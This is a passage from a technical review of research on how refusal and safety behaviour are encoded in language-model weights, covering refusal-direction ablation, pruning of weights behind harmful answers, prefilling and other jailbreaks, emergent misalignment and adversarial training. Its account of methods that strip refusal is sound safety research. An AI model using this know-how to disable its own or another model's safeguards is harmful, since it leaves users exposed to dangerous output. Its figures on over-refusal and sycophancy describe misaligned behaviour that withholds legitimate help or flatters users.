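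The math and harmful updates may be similar for reasons unrelated to safety. Both came from short training runs with the same settings on the same aligned model, whereas the developers produced the alignment update with much longer training on other data. This difference in training can't explain why the math update was closest to the safety update in the other models, but those models had learned little safety. Safety tuning lowered Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's aligned version scored 1.74, so the safety update may contain little of what makes a well-trained model refuse.

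The study therefore shows that taking the largest directions of an alignment update does not isolate safety, because those directions are not exclusive to it. Smaller or nonlinear structures could still be.

### Sensitive directions can be small

Since the energy of a change need not track its effect, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, define a safety subspace by its sensitivity instead. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, the drop in the log-probability of safe answers is approximately

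$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the model's output probabilities respond to a change along each direction in weight space. Suppose there are two directions, with sensitivities of 100 and 0.01, and an update of length 1 has only 1% of its energy along the sensitive one. That direction contributes $\tfrac12 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ to the drop, and the other contributes 0.005. One percent of the energy does 99% of the damage, and a measure of energy would miss it.

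Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions were much more sensitive than the rest. The small number of answers may exaggerate this difference. If each answer contributes one gradient, the estimate can have at most 100 nonzero sensitivities.

They then fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion weights, on seven datasets and calculated a similar score for each update. With full fine-tuning, the score separated harmful data and bad medical or financial advice from ordinary data. It did not clearly distinguish one set of 100 benign-looking examples chosen because they weaken safety. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. Doubling an update quadruples its score, so some of the separation may reflect the size of the updates rather than their direction.

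This is moderate evidence for a sensitive subspace that the comparison of strongest directions could have missed. The same directions could be just as sensitive for ordinary answers, so it is not evidence that the subspace serves only safety. Springer and colleagues also argue that the sensitive directions rotate as the weights change. If so, a region found before fine-tuning might not match the sensitive directions afterward.

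### Why a refusal direction doesn't need its own weights

This is consistent with the finding that one direction in the residual stream can control refusal. Suppose an early layer computes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that the network uses for every task. A later layer writes $a+b$ along a refusal direction and $a-b$ along an orthogonal arithmetic direction. Ablating the refusal direction at that later layer removes $a+b$ but leaves $a-b$ intact, so the network stops refusing but can still do arithmetic.

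Refusal and arithmetic both use the early weights that compute $a$ and $b$. If fine-tuning on arithmetic changes these weights, $a+b$ changes too, and the model may stop refusing even though training did not change the later weights that write to the refusal direction. Freezing only the later weights would not protect refusal, and freezing the early ones would interfere with learning arithmetic.

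Ponkshe and colleagues draw the same distinction in general terms. Steering experiments find directions that control a behavior in one fixed model. The claim that the weights contain a safety subspace is much stronger, because that subspace would have to be specific to safety and survive further training. Steering does not show that a direction is unique, since many vectors can have the same effect.

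Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations and found that those from two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those from math problems. This test could easily miss a refusal direction. If the activations for each set of prompts span 100 directions, one extra direction shared by the harmful sets would raise their overlap by only 0.01, and differences in topic or format could hide that increase.

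## Does alignment training concentrate the weights behind harmful answers?

The searches for a safety region described so far mostly looked for whatever makes a model refuse. Orgad and colleagues mainly studied a model's ability to write a harmful answer once refusal has failed. They found that zeroing about one weight in 100,000 greatly weakens this ability in aligned models, with a much smaller effect on benign abilities. In most of the base models they tested, harmful and benign abilities were harder to separate. It is less clear that alignment training causes this difference or reduces the number of weights involved.

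### Scoring weights by which way they push

To get harmful answers to score, Orgad and colleagues removed refusal from each model and collected its answers to 412 AdvBench requests. They then scored every weight with

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,W_{ij}\cdot \nabla_{W_{ij}}\mathcal{L}(x)\,\right],$$

where $x$ is a harmful request paired with a harmful answer. This is the SNIP score without the absolute value. Zeroing a weight with a negative score makes the harmful answer less likely, and zeroing one with a positive score makes it more likely. The method prunes only the weights with the most negative scores.

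Before pruning, the researchers excluded weights that matter for benign tasks, which they identified from 412 ordinary instructions and answers. Here they kept the absolute value, because a weight with a large effect on benign answers is worth protecting whether that effect is positive or negative. They then pruned the weights in the top fraction $q$ for harmful answers that were not in the top fraction $p$ for benign ones, using a set difference as in the original refusal study. They chose $p$ and $q$ on separate requests, looking for low harmfulness with little loss of trivia accuracy.

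The pruned sets contained roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights, about as many as in five to ten MLP neurons of the textbook transformer. The published settings for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct imply that the exclusion step discarded around 70% or more of the top-scoring weights. Most of the weights that are most important for harmful answers are therefore important for ordinary answers too.

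This count isn't comparable to the 3% figure for refusal, which Wei and colleagues obtained with an unsigned score in older models. Their figure measures how many weights they had to remove before a model stopped refusing, while this count measures how many must be removed before a model stops giving harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues also pruned refusal with signed scores, but they used the same $p$ and $q$ for both behaviors, which is why the two sets of weights are similar in size. We can't tell from these numbers whether harmful answers depend on more or less of the network than refusal does.

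### How much harmful answering remained

The main tests used held-out requests in five categories of harm. An intact model refuses most such requests, so Orgad and colleagues used several known jailbreaks to get past refusal and measure the model's ability to answer them. They scored the answers with the same 0-to-1 classifier as in their refusal experiments. The table gives the scores before and after pruning for three of the additional attacks.

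| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests with a role-play prompt | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Many examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Prior fine-tuning on benign data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Pruned models often went back to refusing even when the attacker had already written the start of a harmful answer for them (an attack called prefilling), so a lower score under these attacks could come from stronger refusal alone. A more informative test combines prefilling with the removal of refusal. In that test, pruning lowered the Llama model's score from 0.67 to 0.35, a necessity of 48% on the formula given earlier. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Two of the three pruned models therefore still had considerable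 ability to give harmful answers, although their scores had dropped sharply under most weaker attacks.

When a pruned model could no longer refuse, it often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. Its answers to trivia questions stayed as coherent as before, so the breakdown was fairly specific to harmful requests.

Fine-tuning the pruned models on a small set of harmful examples largely restored their ability to give harmful answers. A judge model rated these answers as less useful to an attacker than those from unpruned models with the same fine-tuning, because some had the format of a harmful answer without its substance. So few examples could hardly have taught the models everything in their answers, so most of the knowledge must have survived the pruning.

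### Random, next-ranked and factual weights

To test whether zeroing any 80,000 weights would do damage, Orgad and colleagues pruned random weights, with the same number from each matrix and the same distribution of sizes as the original set. Neither harmfulness nor general ability changed.

In a second control, the researchers tested the ranking by leaving the top-scoring weights in place and pruning the next group down. This also reduced harmfulness, but less than pruning the top group did. The gap was modest in the Llama model and large in both Qwen models, and it widened under stronger attacks. The ranking is therefore informative, but the set of weights it identifies has no sharp boundary, much as Li and colleagues found for refusal regions.

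The third control tested whether the method can isolate any ability it is applied to. Orgad and colleagues used it to select the weights behind correct answers to trivia questions. Pruning those weights lowered trivia accuracy and harmfulness roughly in proportion in all three models, so the method does not make every ability separable. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, though, because the harmfulness score rewards specific information. A model that has lost facts should also score lower on harmfulness, whereas a model can lose the ability to write malware and still know the capital of France. One failed case is also little evidence of how many other abilities would separate as cleanly as harmful answering.

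### Transfer between types of harm

If the pruned weights held separate skills for each type of harm, pruning the weights found with malware requests should not affect hate speech. To test this, Orgad and colleagues divided the scoring requests by type and removed any that also belonged to the type being tested. For example, they excluded requests for malware that steals personal data when testing transfer from malware to privacy violations.

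Changing the weights found with one type of harm substantially reduced harmful answers of nearly every other type. The sets found with different types were not identical, but they overlapped consistently and had almost no overlap with weights for trivia. Unlike the study of ten datasets, this experiment tested whether a set found with one kind of data changes behavior on another kind.

It is still unclear whether the shared weights represent harm in general or support the way a compliant answer to an alarming request tends to be written. Trivia questions are a weak control for the second possibility because their answers are short. Excluding the weights for ordinary instructions is a better safeguard, since many of those instructions call for longer answers.

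### Answering, refusing and recognizing harm

Orgad and colleagues report a double dissociation between harmful answering and refusal. In neuroscience, this term means that damage to one brain area impairs the first of two abilities and spares the second, while damage to another area does the reverse. It is stronger evidence that the two abilities are separate than a single dissociation, which could arise just because one ability is easier to disrupt. Pruning the weights for harmful answers lowered the Llama model's harmfulness score under prefilling from 0.55 to 0.04, and its refusal rate on direct requests rose from 85% to 99%. Pruning the weights for refusal nearly ended refusal and left the model able to give harmful answers. The Qwen 14B model behaved similarly.

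They also report that the two sets of weights are nearly disjoint, but this is weak evidence because the sets came from opposite ends of the same ranking, and no weight can be at both ends. The signed refusal set contained the weights that most suppress harmful answers. The behavioral results are stronger evidence. They show that the two abilities can fail separately but aren't independent, because pruning the weights behind harmful answers made refusal more frequent.

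The two behaviors are also distributed differently across layers. Pruning refusal weights in a short run of layers was enough to match the full effect. For harmful answers, the researchers had to prune the selected weights in half of the Llama model's layers, and in the Qwen models no run covering half of the layers was enough. They note that this counts against the idea that pruning cuts a single step in a pathway, since such a step should show up in a short run.

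The paper also concludes that pruned models still understand harm. Pruning did weaken their recognition of harm, though less than it weakened harmful answering. With prefilling to prevent refusals, the quality of explanations of why a request is harmful fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 in the Llama model and from 5.0 to 3.9 in the Qwen 14B model. The Qwen model's 3.9 is close to the 3.7 it scored after refusal was pruned with signed scores, which the paper counts as damage. The pruned Llama model also labeled 32% of benign requests as harmful, up from 2%.

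### Over-refusal and other costs

Without prefilling, the pruned models rarely explained why something is harmful when asked. The Qwen 14B model declined 1% of such requests before pruning and 99% after.

Responses to benign requests near a forbidden topic also got worse. Models learn to refuse some financial questions, such as how to trade on inside information, so Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless financial questions to test. The Llama model's refusal rate on these rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the 14B model now opened 73% of its replies with an apology, and the 32B model opened 46% that way.

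General benchmarks showed much less damage. Trivia accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.64 in the Llama model and from 0.69 to 0.65 in the Qwen 14B model, and average accuracy on the six benchmarks from the original refusal study fell by 0.05 and 0.04. Of the general abilities, instruction following declined most, apparently in part because the models had become more cautious.

Pruning to reduce sycophancy did similarly narrow damage. Shapira and colleagues found that their pruned models could still learn the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, but accepted fewer good corrections.

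### Base and aligned models

Orgad and colleagues propose that alignment training makes harmful answering separable. To compare models, they pruned each one at many levels and plotted harmfulness against trivia accuracy. The two abilities should decline together if they use the same weights, but harmfulness should drop steeply while accuracy barely changes if they are separable.

The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness achieved with a drop in trivia accuracy of at most five percentage points. The researchers tested all the models with prefilling. For the last column, they also removed refusal, a test they ran only on instruction-tuned models.

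| Model | Reduction, refusal intact | Reduction, refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 47.5% | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 93.5% | |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 93.4% | |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 94.0% | 90.8% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 18.3% | |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 65.5% | 12.2% |

These reductions come from the same collection of requests that supplied the scoring data, and each is the best result at its budget. This probably explains why the last column looks better than the results on held-out requests.

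The Llama models fit the proposal well, and Mistral-7B-Instruct helps narrow it. Its developers trained it to follow instructions but gave it no explicit safety training. Pruning made it refuse more (83% of requests, up from 40%), which accounts for most of its 65.5%. When refusal was not a factor, pruning gained almost nothing unless it also reduced accuracy. Learning to follow instructions is evidently not enough to concentrate the weights behind harmful answers.

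The Qwen models fit the pattern less well, since their base versions were already almost as separable as the aligned ones. Orgad and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data contained examples of refusal, because the base models refused or gave warnings on 40% to 48% of requests before pruning. But an early checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B did so on 45% of requests, and pruning within the same budget reduced its harmfulness by only 46.4%. Frequent refusals and warnings therefore don't guarantee separability. Pruning raised the refusal rates of the Qwen base models to 79% and 96% but lowered the OLMo checkpoint's rate to 13%.

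Across all the models, larger reductions in harmfulness went with larger increases in refusal (a correlation of 0.66). Some correlation is expected, because refusing is one of the main ways a model can stop giving harmful answers. Nobody removed refusal from the Qwen base models, so it is unknown whether their separability reflects anything more than refusal.

### Which training stage makes the difference?

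OLMo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, so researchers can follow one model from pretraining to reinforcement learning (RL).

| OLMo-3-7B checkpoint | Reduction, refusal intact | Reduction, refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 37.1% | |
| After mid-training | 46.4% | |
| After long-context training | 70.4% | |
| After SFT | 82.4% | 38.5% |
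| After DPO | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| After RL | 99.1% | 72.8% |

With refusal intact, separability rose at every stage, including two before any instruction tuning. With refusal removed, the large change came between SFT and DPO. When the budget is ten points instead of five, the three figures in the last column are 38.5%, 94.1% and 95.6%, so the jump at DPO remains but the apparent decline after RL disappears.

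Orgad and colleagues infer that separation develops in two stages. Training first installs a refusal gate, which pruning can strengthen, and further training then reorganizes the weights behind it. They suspect DPO is responsible, but they did not run the controlled experiment they say is needed to separate the effect of alignment from that of additional training.

The caution is important here because most of the DPO data concerned the general quality of answers, although the paper describes DPO as teaching the model to prefer aligned answers to misaligned ones. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the data for OLMo 3 contained 125,000 pairs that contrast a large model's answer with a small model's, another 125,000 that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 from longer conversations. This stage also changed other behavior,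 more than doubling the rate of sycophantic agreement.

The model also did not become safer overall at this point. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured the rate of unsafe answers at each stage. On one benchmark, the rate fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after SFT, rose with DPO, and ended at 3.9% after RL. On a second benchmark, it was 4.8% after SFT and 9.8% after RL. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) likewise found that training on OLMo's preference data left a model less robust to jailbreaks than SFT alone.

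In the separability study's unpruned checkpoints, the harmfulness score under prefilling fell from 0.59 after SFT to 0.28 after DPO, then rose to 0.45 after RL. With refusal removed as well, the three scores were 0.60, 0.64 and 0.62. DPO therefore left the ability to give harmful answers intact but made it much easier to remove without reducing trivia accuracy.

To find the cause, one could continue training from the SFT checkpoint in two separate runs, one with the full preference data and one without the safety-related pairs. If the jump appeared in both runs, the cause would be preference training in general, or simply more training.

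Orgad and colleagues use "mechanistic compression" to mean that harmful answering comes to depend on a smaller and more separable set of weights. Their results for Llama and OLMo support "more separable" but leave open whether the set gets smaller. Their curves measure reduction in harmfulness against loss of accuracy, and the paper does not report how many weights had to be removed at each checkpoint. The same number of weights could become easier to remove without losing accuracy just because they matter less for answering trivia questions.

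### Pruning before narrow fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, the broad misalignment that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. They used Turner and colleagues' datasets of bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports, with 6,000 examples of each. For each topic, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples, had it respond to the other 1,000 prompts, and scored the weights on those responses. They then pruned the original model and fine-tuned it on the same 5,000 examples.

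An answer counted as emergent misalignment if a judge rated it misaligned and coherent and it fell outside the subject of the training data. The last condition matters because a model trained on risky financial advice will give bad answers about money, which is not a sign of broad misalignment.

Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in all three models and for all three subjects. Pruning weights found with one subject usually also reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on another. This cross-subject test is stricter because the researchers chose the pruning settings by their effect within a single subject. Pruning random weights of similar size had no such effect.

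Pruning limited how far the behavior spread, but the models still learned to give the bad advice. They scored about as high on it as unpruned models did, even for the prompts used to select the weights. Pruning also had some harmful side effects, such as a significant drop in coding ability when the Qwen 14B model lost the weights found with extreme sports prompts.

This fits the proposal by Drake and Eberstadt that narrow fine-tuning uses something already in the model. The pruned weights belonged to the original model, and removing them before fine-tuning made the later misalignment rarer. But most of them are not the weights behind harmful answers. Pruning the harmful-answer weights before fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by a smaller amount.

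### A sparse set without a safety subspace

A small separable set of weights could exist even though Ponkshe and colleagues found no linear subspace distinctive to safety, because the two studies looked for different things. Ponkshe and colleagues took the strongest directions of whole weight updates and asked whether harmful learning was concentrated there. If 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-weight model are of average size, they account for about 0.001% of the sum of squared weights, so a change confined to them could easily fall outside the strongest directions. Orgad and colleagues also excluded the weights that benign tasks need, which Ponkshe and colleagues did not do.

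Model size may also explain some of the disagreement. Orgad and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and found that harmful answering was inseparable at 1.5 billion weights, separable only with significant side effects at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion. Ponkshe and colleagues used models of 1 to 7 billion weights and tested DPO on a 1-billion-weight Llama model. Pruning might not have found a separable set of weights in the smallest of these models either.

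Orgad and colleagues say they showed that the selected weights are necessary for harmful answers, but not that they are sufficient. Keeping only those weights and zeroing all the others destroys the model, since writing a harmful answer also takes grammar, facts and other general abilities. The 40,000 to 80,000 selected weights are the part of the mechanism behind harmful answers that a model can lose while keeping most of its other abilities. The size of the whole mechanism is unknown.

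## Does the way a model is trained to refuse change the footprint, and is a wider one harder to lose?

If refusal is easy to remove because it depends on little of the network, developers could try to train it into more of the network. Researchers have varied the refusals in the training data, changed the training objective, and disturbed the network during training. Several of these methods changed the footprint, but whether they made refusal harder to remove depends on the removal method.

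### Why refusals that open alike share a direction

Refusals in safety training data often open with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, from August 2026, traces the narrowness of refusal partly to this repetition. Its author, Andrey Labunets, starts from the loss on the first token of a refusal. For training example $i$, the gradient of that loss with respect to the final layer's activation is

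$$g_i = Wp_i - w_{r_i}.$$

Here $w_{r_i}$ is the output vector for the refusal's first token, and $Wp_i$ is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current probability for each token. Training moves the activation against the gradient, so it moves toward $w_{r_i}$. If every refusal opens with the same token, every example pushes the activation toward the same vector.

To measure how varied the openings are, Labunets uses the stable rank of a table with one row per refusal and a 1 in the column for that refusal's first token. This equals 1 divided by the share of refusals with the most common opening. If 80 refusals all open with "I", the stable rank is 1. If half of them do, it is 2, and if 16 openings appear five times each, it is 16.

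Labunets tested the idea on OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, using 80 harmful requests and keeping the model's weights frozen. The gradients had a higher stable rank when the refusals came from a larger pool of openings. Their stable rank also rose in the middle layers, where ablation works best. At one of these layers, it was about 2.3 times as high as at the last layer. However, the ratio of the gradients' stable rank to that of the openings ranged from 0.5 to 1.9, so the gradients' stable rank does not rise in proportion to the variety of openings.

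The activations behind refusal were narrow too. Labunets subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the activation on each harmful one. For each of seven sets of 60 harmful requests, the differences had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, out of a possible 60. One small training step on refusals produced changes in the activations with a similar stable rank and, on average, moved the activations along the refusal direction. Training steps on compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way.

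### Varied openings and resistance to ablation

In the most direct test, Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each training run used the same questions but drew the refusals from a different number of openings (1, 4, 8, 12 or 16). To compare the runs fairly, Labunets used the first checkpoint from each that refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank, and ablating the difference in means removed fewer refusals.

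During training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16. If these rates come from the 40 training questions, the drops are 22 and 15 questions, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The trend across five runs is better evidence than this comparison. Ablation also became less effective as training continued with the same openings, so the amount of training matters too.

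A second test used the original model and nine sets of harmful requests that it already refused. Sets whose reference answers had more varied openings gave a higher stable rank, and ablation removed slightly fewer refusals for them. But the sets also contained different requests, so variety in topic could explain the result.

Labunets ablated only one direction at a time. If varied openings spread refusal over several directions, ablating several might remove it just as well, as it did in Qwen3 8B. Labunets does not consider varied openings a complete defense.

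### When a working direction appears

Labunets also compared the released checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, using 60 harmful requests. The base model rarely refused, and ablating its difference in means had almost no effect. After SFT, the model refused nearly all the requests, and ablation removed some of those refusals. Ablation removed substantially more at the later checkpoints, after DPO and reinforcement learning.

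At every layer, the refusal directions from SFT onward were closely aligned with the final model's, and refusal activations had similar stable ranks across these checkpoints. Stable rank therefore can't explain why ablation removed fewer refusals at the SFT checkpoint. The later stages may have made refusal rely more on the existing direction, or removed another mechanism that had kept the SFT model refusing.

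This comparison does not show which stage caused the change, because the checkpoints differ in data, objective and amount of training. The same problem applies to the larger OLMo-3 model, where harmful answers became much more separable between SFT and DPO.

### Three training objectives on three models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied the objective itself in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* by training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. The first was SFT on ordinary refusals and helpful answers. The second was SFT on answers preceded by reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third was odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which trains a model to favor a good answer over a bad one.

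In all three models, each training method produced a different refusal direction, and none matched the base model's. The SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning SFT direction. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions was about 0.8 in the middle layers and fell to 0.72 in the late ones, which corresponds to angles of about 37 and 44 degrees.

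Different prompts would not explain a gap that large in Gemma. When Nguyen and colleagues recomputed a direction from resampled prompts, its cosine with the original stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where it was 0.7 to 0.8. But they used the same random seed for every training run, so we don't know how much the directions from two SFT runs with different seeds would differ.

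The direction from reasoning SFT may also be distinct simply because the Gemma and Qwen models trained this way write out their reasoning before they answer. At the end of a harmful request, they are about to start reasoning, while the other models are about to refuse. Comparing the models just before they refuse would show whether they still differ.

Other results depended on the model. The three directions moved closer together in Gemma's middle layers, but in Qwen only the SFT and ORPO directions did, and in Llama the directions converged little. The components that mattered most also varied. In Llama, the largest effect came from one attention head after SFT and from one MLP after reasoning SFT, while ORPO spread the effect over several MLPs. Qwen relied mainly on MLPs after all three training methods. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO gave many components similar effects, while reasoning SFT concentrated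 the effect in a few MLPs.

The side effects of steering depended more on the model than on the training objective. In Llama, adding the refusal direction at the highest strength tested lowered accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions from 28.5–35.5% to 0–4%, whichever training method was used. Accuracy hardly changed in Gemma, and in Qwen the effect depended on which layers Nguyen and colleagues steered.

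The table gives the success rate of jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and the over-refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Measure | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreak success | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| | Over-refusal | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Jailbreak success | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| | Over-refusal | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
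| Qwen3-8B | Jailbreak success | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
| | Over-refusal | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

ORPO gave the lowest jailbreak success in every model, but its training data differed. ORPO requires pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues used 11,179 pairs built from the safety prompts. The other two methods used 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 ordinary ones. ORPO's advantage could therefore come from having more safety examples.

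The Gemma results also count against a simple link between spread and robustness. SFT and ORPO both spread refusal over many components with similar effects, yet jailbreaks succeeded 13 times as often after SFT. Robustness also depended on the type of attack. The Qwen models resisted most attempts to disguise a request as role-play but were more vulnerable to requests in scrambled text. Even after ORPO, one method of scrambling succeeded 18.3% of the time.

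### Refusal circuits before safety training

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests before any safety training. In *SafeEvo* (October 2026), Yu, Huang and colleagues searched for the parts of the model responsible. They call a set of MLP neurons a refusal circuit if it can produce refusals when all other MLP neurons are turned off. A neuron here is a single output of an MLP weight matrix.

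As in the earlier SafeSeek method, they trained only an on-off mask for each neuron. In simplified form, the search minimized

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(C) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{comply}}(\bar C) + \lambda\,|C|.$$

The first term is low if the circuit $C$ gives refusals a high probability, the second is low if the remaining neurons $\bar C$ give harmful answers a high probability, and the third penalizes large circuits. The circuits contained about 7,700 to 10,400 neurons, less than 1% of the candidates.

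On harmful requests from another dataset, the intact models refused between 16% and 48% of the time. They refused every request when only the circuit's MLP neurons were active and none when only the other neurons were active. The 100% refusal rate is less impressive because the search rewarded the circuit for producing refusals and never for answering harmless requests, so a network that always refuses would have scored just as well. The attention heads also stayed on, so these neurons do not produce refusals by themselves.

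Ablation is a better test of what the models use. Yu and colleagues zeroed each circuit on 159 harmful requests and compared the result with zeroing the same number of random neurons in each weight matrix.

| Model | Measure | Intact | Circuit zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal rate | 55.4% | 0% | 37.7% |
| | Harmful answers | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal rate | 61.0% | 0.6% | 22.6% |
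| | Harmful answers | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Refusal rate | 35.9% | 0.6% | 42.1% |
| | Harmful answers | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

In Llama, the increase in harmful answers came almost entirely from removing the circuit. In Qwen, zeroing random neurons produced an increase more than half as large as removing the circuit did, so general disruption explains much of the effect. The Mistral model in this experiment was instruction-tuned, so only two base models provide evidence that the circuits predate post-training. Their results fit the finding that most of Llama's heads for deferring to a user's opinion also existed before instruction tuning.

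### Following a circuit through safety training

Yu and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B to refuse and searched for the circuit again at each checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's circuit. Over 20 checkpoints, the overlap (Jaccard index) between circuits at consecutive checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78. Later circuits had an overlap of about 0.60 with the base model's circuit. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about three quarters of their neurons.

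Separate searches at a single checkpoint, without a common starting point, found circuits that overlapped by only 0.26 on average, which means two circuits of equal size would share about 41% of their neurons. That is far more than chance, but still low enough to show that the model contains several different sets of neurons that pass the same test. Following one circuit through training is therefore not the same as following the mechanism of refusal. Some of the apparent drift may come from the search settling on a different valid set each time. Repeating the search on unchanged weights, starting from the previous circuit, would show how much.

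The strongest evidence that the circuit matters for learning comes from restricting safety training to it. Yu and colleagues trained low-rank updates that could change only the circuit's neurons and compared them with updates to the same number of random neurons. After SFT with four random seeds, the models gave the following shares of harmful answers.

| Model | Circuit neurons trained | Random neurons trained |
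|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3% | 19.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5.4% | 12.6% |

Where the update is made therefore causally affects what SFT achieves. The advantage was less consistent with DPO. In Qwen, training either set eliminated harmful answers on this benchmark.

Restricting the update also reduced over-refusal. After SFT with the restricted update, Llama refused 1.6% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 18.8% after ordinary LoRA training. But it still gave harmful answers to 62.0% of XSTest's harmful requests, which are worded to resemble the harmless ones. That rate was 64.5% before training, and ordinary LoRA lowered it to 50.5%. The narrower update mainly taught the model to refuse obviously harmful requests. These tests did not include jailbreaks or further fine-tuning, so they don't show whether refusal learned this way is harder to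 remove.

### Latent adversarial training

Another approach is to disturb the network while it trains, so that it learns to behave well even when its activations are slightly wrong. Latent adversarial training (LAT) looks for the most damaging change to the activations and trains the model to withstand it:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

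The early layers $f$ process the input $x_i$, an adversary adds a disturbance $\delta_i$ of size at most $\epsilon$ to their output, and the remaining layers $g$ produce the final output. Training then adjusts all the weights $\theta$ to make the correct answer $y_i$ likely despite the disturbance.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) expected the disturbances used in latent adversarial training (LAT) to spread refusal over more directions. They compared Llama-2-7B-chat with two versions of it, one trained with LAT and the other with embedding adversarial training, which disturbs the token vectors before the first layer. For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they decomposed the activation differences into components.

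Contrary to expectation, LAT concentrated the variance in fewer components. The first two held about 74% of it after LAT, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding training. Most of the increase over the original came from the second component, which rose from about 5% to 20%, while the first rose from 49% to 54%. If these are shares of the squared singular values, the stable rank is 1 divided by the first share. That gives about 1.9 after LAT, 2.0 in the original model and 2.3 after embedding training, so by this measure LAT changed refusal only slightly.

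Abbas and colleagues then ablated refusal directions computed from different versions of the model. The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused.

| Model | Its own direction | Original model's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

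They conclude that LAT makes a model more robust to directions from other models but more vulnerable to its own. The evidence for the greater vulnerability is weak. With their own directions ablated, the LAT model refused 16.9% of the requests and the original model refused 20.4%, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

When the same direction was ablated in both models, however, the LAT model refused more often than the original. This was true for both of the shared directions. The LAT model's direction also removed refusal more effectively than the other one in every model. The LAT model's low score in the first column therefore seems to reflect a better direction for removing refusal, not a weaker refusal mechanism.

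The model with embedding training looked the most robust when Abbas and colleagues ablated its own direction, but it refused only 13.7% of requests when they ablated the LAT model's direction instead. Its own difference in means had missed much of what controlled its refusals. In the models that Labunets trained with varied openings, ablating the difference in means may also have removed fewer refusals because it was a worse estimate of the controlling direction. Searching for the most effective direction in each model would help to rule this out.

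### Spreading refusal over more attention heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, tried to spread safety over more of the network by switching off heads during training. They first scored each head by how much its output lay along the refusal direction:

$$s_h = \frac{|O_h\cdot r|}{\lVert r\rVert},$$

where $O_h$ is the head's output at the last token of a harmful request. A head with output $(3, 4)$ and a refusal direction of $(1, 0)$ scores 3.

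One study tested four chat models released in 2023 and 2024 on 50 harmful requests, ablating the highest-scoring attention heads for each request. Removing a few dozen of a model's roughly 800 to 1,000 heads greatly increased harmful answers. In Llama-2, the same few heads ranked near the top for every request. Jailbreak prompts reduced the combined score of the top eight heads, which suggests that such attacks work partly by suppressing these heads.

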